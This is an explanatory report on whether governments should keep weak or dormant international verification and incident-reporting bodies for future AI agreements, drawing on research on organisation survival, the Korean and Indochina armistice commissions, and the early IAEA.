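# Keeping weak or dormant international AI verification and incident-reporting bodies for later use

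## What weak and dormant bodies are, and why anyone would keep them

Governments that sign an international agreement often create a body to oversee it. The body may check whether each government does what it promised, or collect reports of accidents so that others can avoid repeating them. Many such bodies have at some point lacked the money or authority to do their work, and some have had no work to do. Their members must then either shut them down or pay to keep them in case a later agreement needs them.

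The choice has come up for artificial intelligence (AI) because governments have created several international AI bodies in the past few years. None of these bodies has the right to inspect a company or data centre, and no binding agreement gives them anything to verify.

### The terms

Verification means checking, by inspection, measurement or data, whether the parties to an agreement keep it. For example, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency, which monitors civil nuclear programmes, count the fuel assemblies at a reactor and compare the count with the operator's records. Incident reporting means collecting and sharing accounts of events that caused harm or nearly caused it. For example, governments send aircraft accident reports to the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency that pools them. A lack of legal power damages verification more than reporting,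 because verification requires access to places that somebody may want to keep shut, while a body that collects incident reports can make some use of whatever people choose to send.

A weak body operates but lacks the money, access or powers to do its stated job. One example is the Caribbean Community (CARICOM), a regional trade and cooperation group. It regularly holds meetings and produces plans, but *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* (Gray, 2026) notes that its secretariat has no real enforcement powers and that member states often send delegates who cannot commit their governments. A dormant body exists in law but does not carry out its main task. The International Institute of Agriculture, which governments set up in Rome in 1905 to gather farm statistics, effectively stopped work around 1939, but its members did not dissolve it until 1946 (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild,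 2023, *Governance abhors a vacuum*).

A body can go from weak to dormant and sometimes back. The Arab Maghreb Union, a North African economic group, stopped meeting in 1994 when Libya refused to take over the presidency. A summit in 2001 collapsed because the Moroccan foreign minister stayed away. According to Gray's *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (2018), the group next met in full in 2012, after the Arab Spring.

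### What is left when a body goes idle

Some parts of an idle body can survive while others lapse, so it is a little misleading to ask whether the body "still exists". One part is the legal mandate, the task that its members authorised. Attached to the mandate is a trigger, the rule on who can set the body to work and whose consent they need. The other parts are the staff, perhaps a roster of trained experts and laboratories that someone can call up when needed, equipment, archives, and working relationships between officials of different states.

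Dijkstra and colleagues tracked what happened to such parts after 26 major organisations ended. They scored each organisation from 0 to 3 on legal and institutional continuity, giving a point each if another institution took over its functions, kept its institutional structure, or had a formal legal link to it. A second score, also from 0 to 3, covered assets, based on whether some property passed on, whether a substantial share of the staff did, and whether everything transferred automatically. Nine of the organisations passed more or less whole into a successor, parts of another twelve survived, and only five disappeared without any continuity.

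When international bodies have closed or moved, their staff, property and records have not always stayed together. The United Nations took over the League of Nations' palace in Geneva and about 200 of its officials, although the UN Charter does not mention the League. The European Union took over a satellite centre and a research institute from the Western European Union, a defence alliance, but not the alliance's staff. When UNESCO absorbed the work of an intergovernmental office for computing, it received a couple of boxes of archives. The International Institute of Agriculture in Rome had to dismiss its employees and give its library and papers to the new Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). When the FAO itself moved from Washington to Rome in 1951, two-thirds of its staff declined to go.

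All of these bodies closed, so they are only an indirect guide to bodies that somebody keeps, but they do suggest which parts last. Documents, buildings and legal authority can remain for years at little cost, while staff leave and take with them the knowledge of how to do the job. An organisation can therefore look intact after it has lost the ability to act, and whoever pays its upkeep (the yearly cost of keeping it able to act) should know which parts the money is buying.

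### The case for keeping them

People who want to keep such bodies argue that new ones take a long time to create. States have to agree on membership, voting, money, headquarters and powers, and disagreement over any of these can delay the rest. The international-relations scholar Robert Keohane argued in 1984 that institutions are "easier to maintain than to construct". *Death of international organizations* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni, 2018) quotes this line in reviewing why scholars expect organisations to last. On this view, an existing body also becomes more valuable with age, because officials learn how to use it and governments adapt to its rules.

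Gray argues most directly for keeping such bodies. She writes that stagnation may be "politically useful dormancy", because a body on minimal operations can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and the means of coordination at relatively low cost in case the politics change. This gives members option value, meaning that being able to act later is valuable even if the need never arises.

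Her best example is the Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States created in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid. The organisation lost its purpose when the aid wound down in the 1950s, and talks on a European free trade area, which might have given it a new one, failed. But the members kept meeting and used the meetings to renegotiate the organisation's purpose. In 1961 it became the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which is still active. Because the idle period was short and the members never stopped meeting, the case is better evidence for keeping a weak body than a dormant one.

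Another argument for keeping these bodies is that they would already exist when a shock occurs. After a shock there may be a crisis window, a short period in which governments accept agreements they had refused before. An existing body can use this window, but diplomats may not finish negotiating a new one in time. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's counts fit the claim that such windows exist. The founding of new organisations slowed around both world wars and then rose sharply in the years just after each.

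The second half is shakier. In 1943 governments already had an agricultural organisation, idle in Rome, but they started designing the FAO in Washington without it. The old institute's officials had no part in the talks, because Fascist Italy had sponsored the institute and used it for its own ends. In 1948 American officials could have given the coordination of Marshall aid to the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank or a UN economic commission, but they built a new organisation instead. Both times, the states with the money passed over existing bodies and quickly got a replacement. A defender of standby bodies can fairly answer that an aid committee needs only delegates and a budget, while a verification body needs trained inspectors, tested methods and negotiated rights of entry, which nobody can assemble in a few months. That seems right, but it supports keeping the parts that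 are slow to build, and not obviously the whole organisation.

Another reason to keep a body open is to retain its experts. If it closes, they take other jobs, and the next body has to train people from nothing. But experts also leave bodies that stay open. A consultants' report on CARICOM, quoted in Gray's 2018 article, described a secretariat that had once attracted the best candidates in the region. By 2012 it had a committed core of senior people, many past retirement age, and young recruits who stayed long enough to improve their CVs. CARICOM still had plenty of meetings to run, so a verification body with nothing to verify would presumably find it even harder to keep good people, unless it gave them exercises, research or a related task to practise on.

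### The case for closing them

Keeping a weak or dormant body also has drawbacks. The body loses trust when it is visibly inactive or fails, and its mere existence can give false assurance. A minister who hears that an international body "covers" a danger may stop worrying about it, and a legislature may decline to fund something else. Specialists can be misled too. Gray found that the standard dataset of international organisations recorded the Arab Maghreb Union as "1", meaning that it existed, throughout the years in which it did nothing. The dataset also showed a Central American organisation in continuous existence up to 1992, though that organisation had folded after 1973. Scholars then used such entries to estimate how much good international organisations do.

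Idle bodies also use up money and staff, though how much is less clear than critics assume. Critics usually cite the UN. The Global Observatory's *The Mandate Trap* (2025), summarising a UN review of mandates (the tasks that member states assign by resolution), reports that over 15% of new General Assembly mandates in 2024 came with no new funding, and that the number of such mandates has quadrupled since 2000. Global Issues' *A mandate for change* (2025) quotes Secretary-General António Guterres warning that the UN was spreading its capacities too thin. But these figures are for tasks rather than bodies, and a UN office can keep an inactive task for almost nothing. Gray expected organisations with overlapping purposes to drain staff from one another, but found that the number of competing organisations in a region had no significant effect on which ones were functioning. Competition for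 staff may matter more in verification, because few people can do the technical work, but her data cannot settle that.

A third objection is that a poor body gives governments an excuse not to build a better one. Some theory supports this. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, cite the argument that states prefer a flawed institution they know to an untried one, as long as its results stay above some minimum. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni adds that the first organisation in a field may hold on to the funding, expertise and standards that any rival would need. But in her own data, states replace organisations fairly often, and 61 of the bodies she studied gave way to a formal successor. An inadequate body can therefore delay a better one without preventing it, though in a field that changes quickly, the delay alone may do all the damage.

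The most serious objection for supporters of verification is that a failed body could discredit verification itself. If inspectors miss a violation, or find one and nobody acts, governments may conclude that checking does not work and refuse to rely on it in the next treaty. The cases that Dijkstra and colleagues traced are mildly reassuring. States did shun discredited organisations, and the FAO's constitution does not mention its predecessor in Rome. But in 21 of the 26 cases another institution took up at least part of the work, so the blame stayed with the organisation rather than the task. This may not hold for inspections because, unlike collecting farm statistics or housing refugees, they depend on a suspicious government's willingness to let inspectors in.

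### How common idle bodies are

Two scholars have tried to count. Their figures look inconsistent until one sees what each was measuring.

Gray studied 70 international economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, all with the declared aim of freer trade among their members. For each year, she checked whether the organisation had met, according to the *Yearbook of International Organizations*, and whether its members traded with one another as much as expected. She estimated expected trade with a gravity model, a standard equation that predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between their capitals, and whether they share a border, a language or a colonial history. An organisation counted as alive in a given year if it met at least once and its members' trade matched or exceeded the prediction. It was a "zombie" if it still showed activity but trade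 fell below the prediction, and dead if the *Yearbook* listed it as inactive or did not list it at all, regardless of trade.

About 52% were classed as alive, nearly 38% as zombies and around 10% as dead. These shares appear to pool every organisation over every year, so they do not mean that 38% of the 70 organisations were permanently zombies. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, moved from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013.

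Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that 218 (39%) of the 561 intergovernmental organisations that states founded between 1815 and 2005 had ceased to exist by 2015. (Her 2020 follow-up, *What kills international organisations?*, gives the number as 216.) She counted an organisation as ended if its members dissolved it, its treaty expired, it merged with or was replaced by another, or it went ten years without a meeting or other sign of activity.

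| How the organisation ended | Number |
|---|---|
| A successor replaced it | 61 |
| Members dissolved it | 58 |
| It lapsed through disuse | 48 |
| It merged with another body or joined one | 40 |
| Its treaty expired | 4 |

Successions and mergers account for 101 of the 218 deaths. The other 117, about a fifth of all the organisations in the dataset, ended with no formal successor. This partly explains how Gray could write in 2026 that international organisations "very rarely die outright" when the headline figure is 39%. The definitions also differ, because the dataset counts an organisation as dead after ten years of silence, which Gray, writing about reform, might consider useful dormancy.

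The 48 lapsed bodies are the most relevant to keeping a body for later use. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni reports that most organisations that show no activity for more than ten years stay inactive. She gives no rate of revival, but her observation is a warning against leaving a body dormant for a generation.

### Why they last, and what the counts leave out

Nobody has a settled explanation for why idle bodies persist. Some of it is inertia, since closing an organisation takes a decision and governments do not keep reviewing their interests in every small secretariat. According to The Global Observatory, the UN review found that around 86% of active mandates have no sunset clause or termination review, so nothing forces governments to decide whether to end them. Staff want to keep their jobs and look for new tasks when the old ones run out. Dissolving a body that several countries negotiated can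 also be embarrassing. Gray's statistical work suggests that the quality of the bureaucracy matters too. Organisations were more often zombies or dead when their headquarters were in cities that the US State Department rates as hardship posts, which she took as a sign of trouble in recruiting. They were less often zombies or dead when their officials had real authority. She admits that her models predict living organisations better than zombies.

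Debre and Dijkstra examined a sample of 150 organisations and found that only the size of the secretariat significantly predicted which ones died outright; those with larger staffs were more likely to survive. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni gives more weight to outside shocks such as wars and depressions, and finds that these are most likely to end organisations that are new, have few members or have little central structure. Although the studies disagree about shocks, both suggest that a small standby office would be vulnerable. These reasons for survival have little to do with whether anyone will need the body later, so an idle body's survival is weak evidence that it is worth having.

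Gray's numbers are hard to apply to verification because she measures output by trade, and there is no comparable benchmark for a body whose job is to investigate an attack that may never happen. Such a body would, by design, have no output in a good year. Gray says in a note that organisations could in principle lie dormant until needed, and that this happens more often in security than in economics. Her example is the Regional Security System in the Caribbean, which has done little since the 1983 invasion of Grenada beyond occasional military exercises.

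In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's 2020 article, security organisations are more than twice as likely to end as technical ones. But she puts disarmament organisations in the same category as military alliances, so we can't tell how much of the higher risk comes from alliances that lost their enemy. A verification body is hard to classify anyway, because its daily work is technical but its consequences are political. She also leaves out bilateral bodies and any body that another organisation created, which excludes UN inspection commissions and the rosters that UN officials maintain. An earlier study that she cites found that such offshoots ended at a higher rate than organisations that states founded directly, at least between 1981 and 1992.

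None of the datasets records how often governments called on a body that had been dormant for years, or whether it could still do its job.

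## The armistice commissions in Korea and Indochina

The Korean War ended with an armistice in July 1953, and France's war in Indochina ended with a set of ceasefire agreements a year later. Both settlements relied on commissions of officers from outside countries to monitor the ceasefire. Within a year or two it was clear that the officers could not do most of what the agreements required, but governments kept the commissions anyway. The one in Korea still exists, and the one in Vietnam lasted more than eighteen years before a new body replaced it. The one in Laos adjourned in 1958 and resumed work in 1961, a rare case of governments reviving a dormant monitoring body.

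### What the Korean armistice asked for

The armistice forbade both sides to strengthen their forces in Korea. Paragraph 13(c) let them rotate up to 35,000 troops a month, but only one for one. Paragraph 13(d) let them replace aircraft, armoured vehicles, weapons and ammunition, but only one for one and with items of the same type and effectiveness.

The UN Command, the American-led force that fought for the South, had wanted unrestricted mutual inspections to check this. The northern side refused and proposed a narrower arrangement in December 1951, according to *Die Schweiz und die NNSC* (Zala, Steiner and Bär, 2023), a volume of Swiss diplomatic documents. Both armies would promise to bring in men and weapons only through a few named "ports of entry", and neutral countries would inspect those ports.

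The UN Command nominated Sweden and Switzerland to the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission, which monitored the Korean armistice, and North Korea and China nominated Poland and Czechoslovakia. "Neutral" meant only that a country's combat forces had not fought in Korea. Max Petitpierre, the Swiss foreign minister, worried in 1952 that Switzerland would be a neutral for only one of the warring sides. The commission did split along those lines, and with two members from each camp, it had no one to break a tie.

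The Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission (NNSC) in Korea had twenty inspection teams. Ten were stationed at ports of entry, five in each half of the country, and the other ten waited at Panmunjom, on the ceasefire line, to investigate reported violations. *The Foundation of the MAC and the NNSC* (Jonsson, 2006) gives delegation sizes that add up to about 770 people, but the Swedish Armed Forces' *South Korea, NNSC* puts the total at around 400.

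### How the inspections failed

The inspectors saw almost nothing in the North. They had to give two hours' notice at the Manpo railway station and could not look at original documents. They checked about four trains a week there, and the contents always matched what North Korea had reported. Sinanju had no traffic. Sven Grafström, who led the Swedish delegation, went to Sinuiju in November 1953 with a party of about thirty and found boxes of apples at one station and scrap at another. He thought that real control would take about a hundred inspection sites on each side instead of five.

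The mobile teams were supposed to cover the gaps. In October 1953 the UN Command asked for one to visit Uiju airfield because it had intelligence that North Korea had smuggled in crated jet fighters after the ceasefire. The Polish and Czechoslovak members first argued that a host could refuse such a team, then objected to the wording of the request. When the team finally arrived, it found no crates, and the base commander refused to show the Swiss member the aviation journal. The four delegations could not agree on what to report, so they reported nothing.

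The South was more open at first, but in April 1954 it imposed restrictions like those in the North, and inspectors there could no longer see the original documents either. South Korea's government had never accepted the commission as neutral. Around New Year 1955, its chief of police told the Poles and Czechoslovaks that he could not guarantee their safety. Later that year, American soldiers used tear gas to stop a crowd from storming an inspectors' compound at Inchon.

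The voting made these problems worse. According to Zala and colleagues, the decision went to the North whenever the Swiss abstained, so the Swiss routinely voted with the Swedes. In its first six months, the commission could not produce a single joint report on imports of war material.

For the UN Command, the commission was worse than none because it made only the UN side visible. The American scholar Fred Iklé, whom Jonsson quotes, said the commission could do nothing about the North's build-up, "but it inhibited the US response". In a May 1956 note to Beijing, reproduced in *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in Korea* (1956), Britain called the Polish and Czech inspectors in the South "an inequitable burden".

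### The standby right that the UN Command turned down

Sweden and Switzerland had been trying to get out of the Korean commission since 1954. The head of the Swedish delegation, Paul Mohn, wanted to abolish it, while his government proposed shrinking it. The US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, May 4, 1956* (1956) records the slow bargaining. In August 1955 the number of inspection teams fell from five to three in both North and South Korea. In October the Swiss and Swedes proposed withdrawing the remaining teams to the demilitarised zone, and in January the Communist side offered to keep one team each in the North and South.

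On 31 May 1956 the UN Command announced that it would suspend the inspections on its own territory for as long as the other side stayed in default. It pointed out that it had filed 1,969 reports on war material, while the North had filed 162, none of which listed any aircraft.

The northern side then improved its offer and said it would accept a Swedish plan from March, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of a Conversation, Department of State, Washington, June 4, 1956* (1956). Under the plan, the teams would withdraw to the demilitarised zone, but the commission would keep the right to send out mobile teams when needed. This would have made the commission a standby body with a trigger that both sides accepted. The UN Command rejected the plan, and the teams began leaving the southern ports on 9 June.

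Britain was annoyed by the refusal. According to the US State Department's *Circular Telegram From the Department of State to Certain Diplomatic Missions*, Britain objected that it contradicted the allies' own note of 28 May and ruled out a withdrawal by agreement. American officials answered that they could not concede a right to send teams back into the South while the North was still in breach.

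The refusal probably prevented few actual inspections. The commission already had mobile teams, and Uiju had shown that two members could delay one until there was nothing to find. But a withdrawal by consent would have preserved a legal right that could be used once relations improved. The UN Command's suspension was also "provisional", and it is still in force seventy years later.

Next, on 21 June 1957, the UN Command declared that it would not be bound by the arms limits in paragraph 13(d) until the military balance had been restored, citing North Korea's build-up. Time's July 1957 article *The End of 13D* reported that North Korea had ended the war with no jets and now had more than 500 jet fighters and 25 airfields.

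The build-up was only part of the reason. The UN commander had proposed abolishing the commission and cancelling both clauses as early as January 1955, and the South Korean scholar Kim Bo-Young, cited by Jonsson, argues that the 1956 suspension was meant to clear the way for nuclear-capable weapons. American nuclear missiles and artillery arrived in January 1958. Zala and colleagues add that Washington wanted to get rid of the commission because it would otherwise have had to record a violation by the UN side. Both governments found the commission inconvenient because each meant to rearm.

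### Why nobody closed it

After June 1957 the Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission in Korea had no inspections to carry out and no arms figures to check. It received reports on troop movements, evaluated them and passed them on. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency concluded in 1970 that the commission had no function left.

The commission also became much more popular. South Korea and the United States had wanted to dissolve it, but once it stopped verifying anything and no longer stood in the way of rearmament, they came to see it as useful. They also feared that closing it would hand the North a propaganda victory. The North had always liked the commission, partly because it provided a platform. President Syngman Rhee, whose government had let crowds besiege the inspectors, praised the Swedes and Swiss on Swiss radio in 1959.

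The Swiss stayed for reasons that had little to do with Korea. They did not want to look subservient to American policy by leaving when Washington wanted them to, and later they did not want to be cited as witnesses that the UN side had broken the armistice. Staying also required fewer people over time, as the Swiss delegation shrank from 96 to 14 on the day the inspections ended, then to 12, and to nine by early 1959. There were also legal reasons to keep the commission. A planning paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library that considered deactivating it noted "legal and other difficulties".

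The remaining officers talked to parties that were not talking to each other. When North Korea seized the American spy ship *Pueblo* in January 1968, the Polish and Czechoslovak heads of delegation used their contacts with the northern side to try to mediate, and the crisis ended after eleven months of negotiation. In the early 1970s, North and South Koreans held friendly meetings in the commission's building. The commission also had a small success at enforcement in March 1970, when American guards appeared in the Joint Security Area, the shared compound at Panmunjom, with automatic weapons that the rules forbade, and the Swiss head of delegation told them to go back to their old weapons.

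Much of this comes from the delegates' own dispatches, and the delegates had an incentive to tell their capitals they were useful. Swiss reporters repeatedly claimed that the commission's presence alone had prevented a new war, and Jonsson also thinks it helped. But the tens of thousands of American troops in Korea over the same period explain the absence of war at least as well. In August 1976, North Korean soldiers killed two American officers with axes in a fight over pruning a tree, a few hundred metres from the commission's huts. Both sides went on high alert, and the commission played no direct part. It was useful as a channel of communication, but the evidence that it deterred anyone is weak.

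### Panmunjom since the Cold War

The channel depended on the Polish and Czechoslovak delegations, which could stay only with North Korea's consent. In March 1991 a South Korean general became the UN Command's senior member on the Military Armistice Commission, the joint body to which the neutral commission reported. North Korea objected that South Korea had never signed the armistice, and it stopped attending the joint body's meetings. By then Poland and Czechoslovakia were no longer allies of North Korea. When Czechoslovakia split in 1993, North Korea expelled the Czechoslovak delegation within four months, although the UN Command recognised the Czech Republic as the country's successor. The Poles had to leave their northern camp in early 1995, and that May the Swiss and Swedes lost free access to the northern half of the compound.

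Poland never gave up its seat on the Korean commission, and its officers now visit about twice a year, entering through South Korea. Five Swedes and five Swiss live year-round in a camp a few metres from Panmunjom. The Korea Times (2015) described them as the village's only permanent residents. The whole operation cost about $4 million a year around 2010.

The officers' duties have grown since 1960. In 2005 the UN commander asked them to watch the big annual American and South Korean exercises and judge whether they were defensive, because the North called them preparations for attack, according to Stars and Stripes' *DMZ commission marks 3000th meeting* (2007). The officers now also inspect guard posts, weapon positions and military units, investigate suspected ceasefire violations, and teach South Korean officers about the armistice. The Swedish Armed Forces say that these "expanded tasks"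 make up most of the work, and that there is no contact with the northern side at present. Until 2014 the officers opened the northern door of their hut to signal that a new report was ready, but they stopped when North Korea called this an offensive gesture.

The commission is verifying again, but only on one side and at that side's invitation. This has some value because an outside officer who has watched an exercise can contradict a false claim about it, and the work keeps ten people in practice at inspecting soldiers, which the commission's old paperwork did not. But neither they nor anyone else has practice at checking imports through a northern port, because North Korea stopped allowing those checks in February 1954.

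The member governments describe the commission's purpose in broader terms. In the Swiss government's *2022 Joint Statement by Neutral Nations Supervisory Commission Member States*, they reaffirmed a "long-term commitment to contribute to a permanent peace solution". The Swiss head of delegation in the mid-1990s was franker, and thought nobody could realistically expect the armistice institutions to revive. He still wanted a minimal presence because relations between the two Koreas were so unpredictable. This argument from option value is not unreasonable at about $4 million a year. Jonsson adds that dissolving the commission would concede that the armistice does not work.

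The harshest critic, former UN Command adviser James Lee, says that the commission was never truly neutral and was a "defunct agency" from within its first year. North Korea has not recognised the commission since 1995, so it would have to consent before the commission could work with both sides again, just as it would have to consent to a new body.

### Three commissions for Indochina

In July 1954, a conference in Geneva created three commissions similar to the one in Korea, for Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia. Each was called an International Commission for Supervision and Control, usually shortened to International Control Commission. Each had one neutral member, India, one Western member, Canada, and one Communist member, Poland. Library and Archives Canada calls this arrangement a "troika". India chaired all three commissions and every team under them. Gadkar-Wilcox notes that India saw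 the commissions as a chance to keep foreign powers from intervening in the region.

The Geneva agreement for Vietnam let the commission adopt ordinary recommendations by majority, since its three members could not tie. The commission had to be unanimous on the most serious matters, such as one army entering the other's zone. If it was not, it sent majority and minority reports to the conference powers. Field teams were also supposed to report unanimously but could submit minority reports, according to the Government of Canada's *International Commissions for Supervision and Control (ICSC)*.

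In Vietnam the commission had seven fixed teams in the North and seven in the South, each confined to a set area around a port, airfield or railway. Mobile teams were to patrol the areas in between, but they never worked as intended, according to *International Commission for Supervision and Control*, the Canadian defence department's history of the mission.

In the first year the commission oversaw the French withdrawal and the handover to the two Vietnamese governments, because everyone wanted both. That history calls its attempt to keep out new weapons "a complete failure". Fixed teams could act only when all three countries agreed, which tended to happen after the ship had unloaded. Both governments also kept inspectors away from ports and airfields when illegal cargo came in, and the teams never found any.

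The Canadians mainly blame the Geneva terms, which gave the commission no power to act where the parties disagreed. They also admit that none of the three member states, including Canada, was fully objective. Better voting rules would have sped up the teams but would not have given them access to closed ports.

The commission could reach findings when India chose a side. On 2 June 1962 it issued a Special Report, in which India and Canada concluded that North Vietnam was sending men and arms into the South and that American military aid to the South also broke the Geneva terms. The US State Department's *Editorial Note* on the report lists a Polish dissent, an Indian rebuttal, and letters from the commission protesting that both Vietnamese sides were obstructing inspections. The US government published all of these documents a month later, but no one was prepared to act on either side's violations,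 and the fighting grew worse.

In March 1965, as the American bombing campaign began, North Vietnam told the commission it was no longer welcome in Hanoi, and the seven northern teams left. Canada had 82 military personnel on the mission at the peak in 1955 and still had about 20 in 1970. Two Canadian soldiers and a Canadian diplomat died while serving on it.

Like the Korean commission, the one in Vietnam became a channel for passing messages. In 1963 Mieczysław Maneli, a Polish member whose memoir is listed in Clemson University's bibliography of the war, carried messages between Hanoi and the South Vietnamese president's brother. He later defected to the United States. The Canadian commissioner Blair Seaborn took American warnings to Hanoi in 1964 and 1965. Neither effort stopped the war, and carrying messages for Washington did not help Canada's standing as an impartial inspector.

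### Laos, where the commission came back

The Laos commission had an easier start. In 1957 the royal government and the Communist Pathet Lao agreed to form a coalition, and in May 1958 they held elections. The government then said that the commission's work was done. In July 1958 India and Canada voted, over Polish objections, to adjourn it without setting a date to meet again. Its staff all went home, but the commission was not dissolved, and the resolution allowed it to reconvene.

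By the end of 1960 Laos was in civil war, with Soviet aircraft supplying one side and the United States the other. India proposed recalling the commission that December. The Western-backed government in Vientiane did not want it back, and in February 1961 the king suggested a new commission of Cambodia, Burma and Malaya. Cambodia and Burma declined. In late April Britain and the Soviet Union, as co-chairmen of the Geneva Conference, called for a ceasefire and asked India to convene the old commission. Its members met in Delhi within days and reached Laos about two weeks after the request. They reported that the ceasefire was broadly holding, and a new conference on Laos opened in Geneva on 16 May.

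This is the best evidence in either family that keeping a body on paper can help. The governments had first tried to set up a new commission but could not fill its seats. The old one already had agreed members, a chairman and a legal basis. The United States had made a ceasefire a condition for talks, and somebody had to confirm one quickly.

But the commission may have returned faster because the same three countries had been running the Vietnam commission next door all along and still had officers and diplomats who knew the work. Its existence also made no difference for four months while the outside powers disagreed about using it, and its return depended on a decision by the British and Soviet governments.

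The revived commission helped the powers reach the 1962 agreement on Laos, but it was no better at inspection than before and could not verify compliance. The agreement gave it a new mandate, to supervise the departure of foreign troops, and improved its rules by letting a majority start an investigation. But the commission still needed the Lao government's consent, and the Pathet Lao kept it out of the areas they held. A few dozen North Vietnamese soldiers left through its checkpoints, and thousands stayed.

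### Paris, 1973

When the United States and North Vietnam settled in January 1973, they did not reuse the Vietnam commission, which had been in place for eighteen years. The Paris Agreement instead created the International Commission of Control and Supervision, with Canada, Poland, Hungary and Indonesia as members. The old commission could not be reused partly because South Vietnam no longer trusted its chairman, India, which had raised its mission in Hanoi to an embassy the year before. South Vietnam would no longer deal with India at all. A disadvantage of keeping a standing body for years is that its members make enemies in the meantime.

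The failures of monitors in Korea and Indochina did not deter governments from setting up new ones, but governments learned little from those failures about how to design them. The old commission in Vietnam had failed publicly for most of its existence, yet the negotiators still wanted a monitor, and two of the old commission's three members agreed to serve again. The negotiators also left the main design faults in place. The new commission had two Communist and two non-Communist members, as in Korea, and the agreement required it to act unanimously. The Indochina commissions of 1954 had likewise copied the port teams from Korea, only a few months after Mohn had called for abolishing the Korean commission.

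Canada is the exception. According to the Government of Canada, it joined the new commission on the condition that it could withdraw if the commission proved ineffective. It also let its delegation speak openly to the press about violations that the commission could not agree to report. Canada had left by the end of July 1973, and Iran replaced it. Canada's earlier experience did not stop it from joining but did make it quicker to leave, and the new commission lost its most outspoken member after six months. The collapsing ceasefire was partly to blame, and would have made the Canadians unhappy whatever their earlier experience.

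The Korean commission failed in a similar way, but the Swiss saw it differently and count it as the start of their military peacekeeping. Zala and colleagues say it let the government argue at home that such missions were compatible with neutrality. Participants can evidently value a monitor that did not work if it served some purpose of their own.

The clearest damage was to American opinion of inspection. Washington had treated the Korean commission as essential during the armistice talks, but by 1955 the US commander in Korea wanted it abolished. The United States still accepted monitors with much the same weakness in 1962 and 1973, when it badly wanted a settlement. Because a government that wants to end a war will accept a poor monitor to get an agreement, these cases are limited evidence about peacetime treaties. In peacetime, a government that has lost faith in inspection can refuse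 to sign without immediate consequences.

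## The International Atomic Energy Agency before the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957 and carried out no inspections for its first five years. In 1968 governments finished negotiating the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and named the agency as the treaty's inspector. People who want an international AI agency often cite this history as evidence that it helps to set up a body early. The IAEA was available when governments needed an inspector, but it was already active by then, and governments still had to renegotiate many of the inspection rules.

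### An agency with nothing to inspect

The agency grew out of a speech that President Eisenhower gave to the UN in December 1953. David Fischer, in *Looking back* (1987), lists four tasks that Eisenhower intended for it. The agency would reduce American and Soviet stocks of bomb material, distribute the material to countries short of electricity, check that they used it peacefully, and spread nuclear know-how. Fischer, who worked there from 1957 to 1981, says that none of the four was likely to happen soon when the agency opened. Nuclear power was still far from competitive, and there was a glut of nuclear material. The United States had pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, but according to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1997), almost none of the pledged material reached Vienna.

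The agency's checks, called safeguards, are meant to verify that no nuclear material has gone into weapons. In the late 1950s nobody seriously proposed such checks in the countries that had nuclear weapons, or in Eastern Europe. They would have applied to Japan, the developing countries and perhaps Western Europe. India led the opposition among developing countries, with Soviet support. By 1961 the Soviet Union was describing safeguards as a spider's web that capitalists had designed to throttle the nuclear progress of poorer nations.

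The agency's Board of Governors held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. In June 1958 it rejected, by 17 votes to 6, an Indian proposal to do without a safeguards division for the time being, and a Canadian physicist became the division's first member a month later. Hans Grumm, who had run the safeguards department, writes in *IAEA safeguards* (1987) that in 1959 it had five professionals and two secretaries, with no inspectors, no separate budget and no facilities to check.

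The countries that sold nuclear technology added to the agency's difficulties. The United States preferred to supply reactors and fuel under its own agreements, with its own inspectors, partly because this let it choose its partners and partly because the agency had no working system of checks. But the agency could hardly develop one while its most important member bypassed it.

The agency suffered a worse setback over Euratom, the nuclear organisation of the six Common Market countries, which already had its own inspectors. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom check the material America supplied to its members. The agency's American director general, Sterling Cole, protested to Eisenhower by telegram. The American governor on the Board warned the State Department that "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished". Eisenhower and the State Department cared more about binding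 West Germany into Western Europe, so the agreement went ahead. It shut the agency's inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. It also left the Soviet Union with no outside check on West Germany, the country it distrusted most, and so with little reason to help the agency build a safeguards system.

Fischer writes that by 1961 some observers were asking whether it had been sensible to create the agency, since existing UN bodies could have provided most of its services. Their doubts were reasonable given the evidence at the time.

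### What the agency built while demand was low

The first job came from two friendly governments that wanted to break the deadlock. Canada supplied three tons of natural uranium for a Japanese research reactor, and Japan asked the agency to safeguard it. In January 1959 the Board approved a set of rules for that one reactor, by 16 votes to 2 with 4 abstentions. The argument took several days, and the Board clearly could not repeat it for every shipment, so the staff began drafting general rules.

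After two years of redrafting, the Board approved *The Agency's Safeguards* on 31 January 1961. It applied only to reactors producing up to 100 megawatts of heat, which in practice meant research reactors. Fischer quotes a description of it as "one of the most convoluted pieces of verbal expression in history". That June the Board added rules for inspectors. A government could reject individual inspectors, was entitled to at least a week's notice of an ordinary inspection, and could decide where inspectors entered the country and which route they took. These rules were weak, but many governments were shocked at having to admit foreign inspectors at all, and worried about industrial espionage.

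The agency's inspectors gained early practice because a few governments were willing to be inspected before they had to be. The inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a very small research reactor in Norway. The agency also signed agreements that year with Pakistan, Yugoslavia and Congo. The United States invited it to practise on three American research reactors and a power reactor, although no agreement required America to accept inspection. In 1967 ten inspectors spent part of August and September at a plant in New York State that was extracting plutonium from ten tons of used fuel, and they accounted for all but 0.3% of the nuclear material.

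The Soviet position changed sharply in June 1963, when the Soviet governor, Vassily Emelyanov, voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size. He told a startled Board that his country had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task. Fischer thinks the main reason for the change was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme. Relations with Washington had also improved after the Cuban missile crisis, and Moscow may have regretted helping China towards a bomb.

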